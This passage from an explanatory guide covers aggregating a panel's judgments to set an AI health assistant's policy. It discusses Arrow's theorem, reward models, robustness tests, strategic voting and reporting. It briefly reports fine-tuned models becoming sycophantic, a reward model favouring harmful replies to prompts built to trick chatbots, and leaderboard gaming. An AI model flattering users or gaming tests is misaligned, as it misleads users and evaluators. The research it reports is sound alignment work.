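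Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method works if people's opinions change gradually as the distance between answers in this space grows. That condition may not hold for health advice. "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" could be close together because they share most of their words, though members would judge them very differently. The test used a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in real training data.

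### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Majority contests have a different weakness, which is that they may not produce a winner. Smits (2025), in *Numerical Judgment Aggregation*, gives the standard example with three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

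The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the difficulty isn't confined to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn members' rankings into a collective ranking. If there are at least three options and a finite number of members, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
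- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each member orders those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preference for one option over another always prevails.

Majority voting fails the second condition, as the three-voter example shows. The Borda count fails the fourth, because B overtook A in the collective ranking when the clinicians and the manager moved B above C, although nobody had changed their order of A and B. A developer who pools rankings has to give up at least one condition, and the theorem doesn't establish which one matters least.

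Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out every fair way of pooling judgments, though people sometimes read it that way. It doesn't apply when there are only two options, and single-peaked rankings like the health panel's can't produce a majority cycle. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use ratings. The mean orders policies A and B using only their ratings, never produces a cycle and has no dictator. It avoids Arrow's result because ratings contain information that rankings lack, but this helps only if the members' ratings are comparable.

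A developer can also break a cycle by choosing at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes a lottery that no other lottery would beat on average in majority contests. For the three voters above, it gives each option a one-third chance. Halpern and colleagues also report a theoretical advantage over the Borda winner. When annotators nearly always choose what they prefer, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare achieved is at least about twice as large for the Borda winner as for the lottery. But if one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses it. The health panel would get A every time, so the lottery would not help the three members who oppose it.

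### Keeping more than one answer

Training a language model on a single target can make a divided panel look almost unanimous. In the usual method, the ideal new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score and β controls how strongly training favours higher-scoring responses. Suppose the health assistant is initially equally likely to follow A, B or C, and the reward model scores them 0.19, 0 and −0.19. If β is 10, the assistant will follow A about 86 per cent of the time, although only four of the seven panel members prefer it.

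One alternative is to keep the distribution of judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to estimate a range of possible scores for each response. People judged half the training data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the models' inputs didn't include which standard was used. A wide range therefore indicated that the two standards might conflict.

The researchers tested these models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one for 25 per cent of the prompts. One of the new models did so for 32 per cent when the researchers used its average scores, but for 13 per cent when they used a score near the bottom of each range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. The improvement came from using the low scores,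 which is itself a cautious pooling rule. Like choosing the policy whose lowest rating is highest, it gives great influence to whichever standard a response fails. Keeping the full distribution of scores is still useful because it lets developers find disputed responses and try several rules on the same data.

Developers can also train several reward models, one for each group of people with similar judgments. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend something similar when people interpret a value in opposite ways. For example, some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, so an average of their interpretations may represent nobody. Halpern and colleagues instead describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the proportions in the data. The system can then show several answers, combine them in one statement, let the user choose, or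 pick a model at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, nobody can gain by misreporting their own. Random choice can also preserve variety in creative writing. For the health assistant, however, it would mean recommending a treatment to four users in seven and referring the other three to a clinician, purely by chance. The members' average expected rating would be 4.9, compared with 6.0 for B. If their ratings also describe how they feel about gambles, every member except patient 3 would rather have B for certain.

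It is usually better to vary the assistant's behaviour for a reason. For example, it could recommend a remedy for a mild cold but refer users with chest pain to a clinician. Members who seemed to disagree about policies A and C may have been imagining different cases. Users could also choose how directly the assistant advises them. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. A user's settings may also be wrong for the person the answer affects, for example when a carer asks on a patient's behalf.

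The last option is to abstain. An assistant that declines to answer disputed questions avoids taking sides openly, but in the running example this comes close to policy C, which two of the patients rated 0. Declining would also be hardest on users who can't easily see a clinician. The developer could instead leave disputed comparisons out of the training data, but the model would then keep whatever tendency it already had. Abstaining makes most sense as a temporary measure while the organisers collect better evidence or reconvene the panel.

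### Behaviour that has to be common to all

Critics of plural outputs can reply that some behaviour has to be the same for everyone, most clearly when it affects people other than the user. Wojtowicz and colleagues study decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. Each patient may favour a different rule, but a hospital can give the kidney to only one of them. Similarly, if an assistant helps one user make a poison, the settings other people choose for their own assistants won't protect them from it.

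Some protections also have to be the same for every user, because users' choices depend on them. Someone can't sensibly choose between a recommendation and a referral if the assistant gives the wrong dose or hides its uncertainty. A user with stroke symptoms may be unable to change a setting, so the assistant should urge everyone with those symptoms to get emergency help.

The developer also needs one set of rules for the defaults, the available options and whether a child can change the settings. Tone, length and the directness of routine advice can vary within those rules, because they mostly affect the person who chose them.

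For the common rules, the panel still needs a single answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. In the running example, the developer could exclude every policy that any member rated 0 and then choose the one with the highest mean. That would leave only B. Organisers should agree on the limit before they see the ratings, because it can change the result. If they required a rating of at least 6 from everyone, they would reject all three policies.

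## Testing and reporting the result

A developer who has pooled a panel's value judgments has no known answers to check the winning policy against, but can test whether the same policy would have won if the organisers had asked in another week, drawn a different panel or chosen other reasonable weights. If a small change of this kind overturns the result, the result is too fragile to present as the panel's settled view. Even a stable result may be wrong, because a biased procedure can give the same biased answer every time.

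| Test | Error it detects | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same members again | Answers that depend on mood or chance | A bias that members have every time |
| Draw a second panel | A result that depends on who happened to take part | Groups that the recruiting method misses both times |
| Predict the answers of members left out | A result that fits only the people who produced it | A bias that everyone on the panel shares |
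| Change the weights and the rule | A result that depends on one disputable choice | Faults in the ratings or in the list of options |
| Ask the people who lost | A result that some members can't accept | Objections from people whom nobody asked |

### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated six of these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the patients and their features appeared. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people. People departed from their usual answer at most 1 per cent of the time on the three choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the three controversial ones. All but five of the 52 changed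 an answer at least once.

People don't seem to have changed their answers because they were rushing. On the controversial choices, they took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they saw little difference between the two patients.

Boerstler and colleagues measured only individuals, and the effect of individual switches on a pooled result depends on the panel's size. Suppose each member of the health panel has a 13 per cent chance of switching sides between policies A (recommend a treatment) and C (refer to a clinician), independently of the others. If the panel were asked again, its four-to-three majority for A would become a majority for C about 31 per cent of the time. With 700 members split in the same proportions, the majority would almost never change, because most of the switches would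 cancel out.

Opinions can also drift over longer periods. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 to write a few sentences about how an AI model should behave, then rate replies from 21 language models. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed 530 of them their old statements. Although 92 per cent agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, 47 per cent chose to edit it. The 92 per cent figure probably overstates stability, because people can more easily endorse their old words than come up with them again, and those who returned may differ from those who did not.

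The returning participants also talked to four models and judged them in several ways. They ranked their highest-rated model first 69 per cent of the time and said they would pay the most for it 72 per cent of the time. But their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, matched their stated preferences only 30 to 39 per cent of the time. Organisers will not find such differences by asking the same question twice in the same format.

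### Drawing a second panel

If 57 per cent of a large population prefers A to C, a random panel of seven will have a majority for A about 65 per cent of the time. Two such panels will therefore agree only 55 per cent of the time. Two panels of 101 will agree about 86 per cent of the time.

Recruiting a second panel is expensive, but organisers can approximate the test by drawing many small panels from one large set of answers. To do this, they need data that show which answers came from the same person. PRISM links every rating to a pseudonymous participant profile. DICES, an earlier data set, has several raters for each conversation and records their demographics.

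Kirk and colleagues drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from PRISM's American and British samples. Each panel chose the language model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited everybody else. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but their choices left non-white people worse off, which an organiser would not see from the overall average alone.

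The models' rankings also depended on where people lived and what they talked about. One model ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among African participants. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, collective preference was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models.

Redrawing panels from the same data can't correct a gap in the original sample. PRISM's participants were all English-speaking workers from one online platform, so no panel drawn from them can show what other people would have said. A new panel recruited by different organisers would be a stronger test, because it would also vary how the organisers edit statements and explain the task. Nobody appears to have repeated a whole public-input exercise such as Collective Constitutional AI in this way.

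Organisers who compare two panels' verdicts should allow for chance agreement. If each panel approves 90 per cent of replies, they will agree on 82 per cent of them even if their verdicts are unrelated. Kraus and Kroll therefore advise against reporting the plain percentage and recommend statistics that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa for two raters, which would be zero in this example.

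### Predicting the members left out

Organisers can also set aside some members' answers, pool the rest and measure how well the result predicts the missing ones. They should set aside all of a chosen member's answers, because a reward model trained on some of them might predict the others well by learning that person's habits.

A model can predict the pooled result well while predicting individuals' judgments poorly. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the four models from transcripts of that person's conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Yet the pooled scores from its rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from the human rankings, although the top two models were swapped.

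A low score can mean that the panel is divided, and even a sensible compromise can get one. In the running example, organisers could predict each member's favourite policy from the majority of the other six. This method gives no prediction for A's four supporters, because the other six are tied, and wrongly predicts A for C's three supporters. Predicting B (lay out options) for everyone would also fail every time, because B is nobody's favourite, even though every member rated it at least 5.

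A high score can also be misleading. The PRISM-X researchers fine-tuned one of their four models on PRISM's pooled ratings, and participants chose its opening reply 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.0 per cent for the original model. But an extra 100 characters in an opening reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57 per cent, and the fine-tuned models wrote longer replies. They were also more sycophantic (too ready to agree with and flatter users), and participants rated sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers allowed for length. If people reliably reward flattery, the result will hold up when researchers ask the same people again, draw another panel or predict the answers of members left out.

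The choice of replies offered can also hide people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Community Alignment, a successor to PRISM, tested four methods of learning people's preferences between values, such as traditional and secular ones. The methods struggled even with PRISM's data because the replies offered were too alike. People can't show that they would prefer a reply that reflects their values if they never see one, however often organisers ask.

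### Changing the weights and the rule

The table shows which policy wins the running example under eight sets of weights.

| Weights | Mean | Median | Majority contests or Borda count | Highest worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | B | A | A | B |
| Equal per group | B | B | Tie | B |
| Equal per comparison | C | C | C | B |
| Each clinician counts three times | C | C | C | B |
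| By agreement with other members | A | A | A | B |
| Share of expected users | A | A | A | B |
| 12 seats: 6 patients, 3 clinicians, 2 carers, 1 manager | A | A | A | B |
| The same, with one seat moved from patients to managers | B | A | A | B |

The mean selects each of the three policies at least twice. Majority contests and the Borda count never select B. Every member ranks the policies either A, B, C or C, B, A, so under both rules the side with more weight gets its favourite. The last rule always selects B because it ignores the weights.

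Organisers should also check how much the weights can change before the winner does. Suppose each clinician counts for k other members. B's ratings then total 31 + 11k and C's total 11 + 18k. Under the mean, B wins when k is between 0.6 and 20/7 (about 2.86), A wins below that range, and C wins above it. Under the other rules that use weights, the winner switches from A to C at k = 1.5.

B's lead is less secure if the patients and the carer are given extra weight. A overtakes B once each of these four members counts for more than 17/13 times as much as each of the others, or about 31 per cent more. A developer who thinks they deserve between 10 and 50 per cent more weight should therefore report that the panel's ratings don't settle the choice between A and B.

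Organisers can run this test with the panel present. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) describes a two-day workshop for two United Nations agencies, where experts and policymakers ranked categories of dried food by their overall impact on trade and health. Montibeller projected the model on a screen and varied the criteria weights and the uncertain estimates until the group was satisfied that the ranking was robust. A fuller analysis followed the workshop. Testing in front of the panel helps members see which of their disagreements affect the ranking. But a group that decides when to stop may do so as soon as it likes the answer, so organisers should fix the range of weights beforehand.

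The choice of rule can matter just as much in real data. *Hidden Consensus* covers 107 prompts, each with three possible responses and three annotators. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two annotators accepted more than one response. With the same judgments, counting only the best-supported response to each prompt put the first of the three responses ahead overall, while counting every response that a majority accepted put the second ahead.

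*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) proposes choosing whichever rule gives the most consistent results on an organisation's own data. This could help a developer choose between equally fair rules. But consistency is a poor reason to choose an unfair rule, since a rule that always selected the same option, whatever stakeholders judged, would be perfectly consistent.

### Removing a few answers

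Organisers can also leave out one member at a time. If they leave out clinician 1 or the manager, A has the highest mean. If they leave out clinician 2, A and B tie. B still wins if they leave out anyone else. B's lead depends on each of these three members, who all prefer C.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on much larger sets of comparisons. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' Bradley-Terry scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

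| Source of votes | Votes removed to change the top model | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 |
| Webdev Arena, human voters | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena, human voters | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 |

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' replies, models ranked 43rd and 45th beat a leading model. MT-bench may be more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions.

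These numbers are less worrying than they seem. Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the winner. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 with almost the same score, so it mattered little which came first. A developer should report near-ties as ties. If two policies for the health assistant were that close, the developer should choose between them for some other reason and state that reason.

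*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that nearly unanimous comparisons can also make a reward model unstable. Suppose people prefer reply X to a bad reply Z 99 per cent of the time, and reply Y to Z 98 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that learns the first figure as 98.01 per cent will predict that people are evenly divided between X and Y, while one that learns it as 99.99 per cent will predict that 99.5 per cent of them prefer X. Organisers can avoid relying on this inference by asking the panel to compare X and Y directly.

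### Asking the people who lost

Some members will lose under any single policy. Kirk and colleagues found that even the language model Americans chose most often had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. Organisers therefore need to know whether the members who lose merely preferred another policy or can't accept the result.

In the running example, organisers can use the ratings to see before the decision who might reject each policy. Three members rated A at 0 or 1, all three patients rated C at 0 or 1, and nobody rated B below 5. Organisers should still ask members after the decision whether they accept it, because people may accept a policy they dislike if they think the procedure was fair, or reject one they rated 5 if they think it was rigged. Organisers can also ask whether members would use the same weights and rule again if they didn't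 know which side they would be on.

A panel member may also say she accepts the result out of politeness, or because she never expected her view to prevail. Silence from people outside the panel is even weaker evidence of acceptance, so a developer could ask organisations that represent groups without a seat on the panel whether they accept the result.

### Strategic answers

Members can also change the result by exaggerating. Patient 1 likes A best, but B wins under the mean. If she lowered her rating of B from 6 to 0, B's mean would fall to 5.14 and A would win with 5.43. The manager could then put B back in front by raising his own rating from 7 to 10. If everyone exaggerated as much as possible, with A's supporters giving B a 0 and C's supporters giving it a 10, the mean would work much like a vote count, and A would win because it has more supporters.

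Wojtowicz and colleagues describe what a procedure needs so that nobody gains from misreporting. The other members' answers must determine each member's menu of possible results, and the procedure must then choose that member's favourite from the menu. Taking the mean fails the second requirement. With the other ratings fixed, patient 1 could get any of the three policies by changing hers, but her honest ratings produce B instead of her favourite, A.

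They prove that separate votes on each question pass the test under their assumptions, if only the direction of each vote counts. But such votes ignore the strength of feeling that made B win. For a small panel whose members have to explain their ratings to one another, the mean may therefore be worth the risk. Organisers can also collect private ratings before the discussion and ask about any that later jump to 0 or 10, though a member may have honestly changed her mind.

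Outsiders can join an open online exercise just to influence the result. Huang and colleagues cite research which found that a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Other researchers have proposed checking voters' identities and limiting how fast they can vote. The choice of aggregation rule also matters. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that ranking models by their average win rate, a relative of the Borda count, makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by training for the test, but doesn't remove the incentive. Developers can also inflate a win rate by submitting near-duplicate models.

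Organisers have the most power to manipulate the result. Anyone who had seen the seven members' ratings could choose the winner and then find a respectable reason for the weights, such as equality for B, medical knowledge for C or the share of users for A. They could also add a criterion because it favours an option they prefer, a bias that Montibeller warns about. Fixing the weights and the rule early guards against this only if others can check the date. Before seeing any answers, organisers should therefore record both in a dated document, along with the planned tests, and give a copy to someone outside the company.

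### What to publish

The report should show who made each choice and what would have happened if the choice had been different. This invented example shows what the developer might publish about the health panel.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of three policies should the assistant follow when a user describes a condition and asks which treatment to take? |
| Panel | Three patients, two clinicians, a family carer and a hospital manager, with details of how the organisers recruited and paid them and how many people declined |
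| Missing groups | Children, people who don't speak English and people who can't easily see a clinician |
| Weights | One per person, because members have equal standing and nobody has shown that any of them judges values better |
| Rule | Highest mean, because the strength of an objection should count |
| Spread of judgments | A: 0 to 10; B: 5 to 7; C: 0 to 9. Four members put A first and three put C first |
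| Sensitivity | B wins if each clinician counts for between 0.6 and 2.86 other members. A wins if its supporters each count for more than 1.31 of the others, or if a majority vote decides |
| Dissent | The reasons of members who reject B, in their own words |
| Reopening | Any member or a patients' organisation may request a review, and one takes place after a year in any case |

The wording of the question matters because it shows what the panel could not decide. Bachmann and colleagues list whether to build an AI system at all first among the choices that need collective input. The health panel was not given that choice, so the developer can't cite the panel's ratings as approval of the decision to offer treatment advice.

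The entry on missing groups should describe the people who actually took part. After collecting their data, Kirk and colleagues reported that even PRISM's "representative" samples differed somewhat from recent census figures. They also published the individual ratings so others can try different weights and rules. A small panel can't publish individual ratings as safely. If ratings are published by role, anyone who knows that the panel had only one carer can identify hers, so the organisers need her consent first.

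The developer should not be the only party able to reopen the decision, because it may prefer to keep a policy that is cheap to run. A review is most useful when something relevant has changed, such as when a trial shows that recommendations lead to more hospital admissions than the panel expected. A review on a fixed date is also useful, because opinions can shift without any such event. In PRISM-X, the share of participants whose statements asked for personalised guidance rose from 42 to 50 per cent in two years, which might matter to a panel that had chosen the same policy for everyone.
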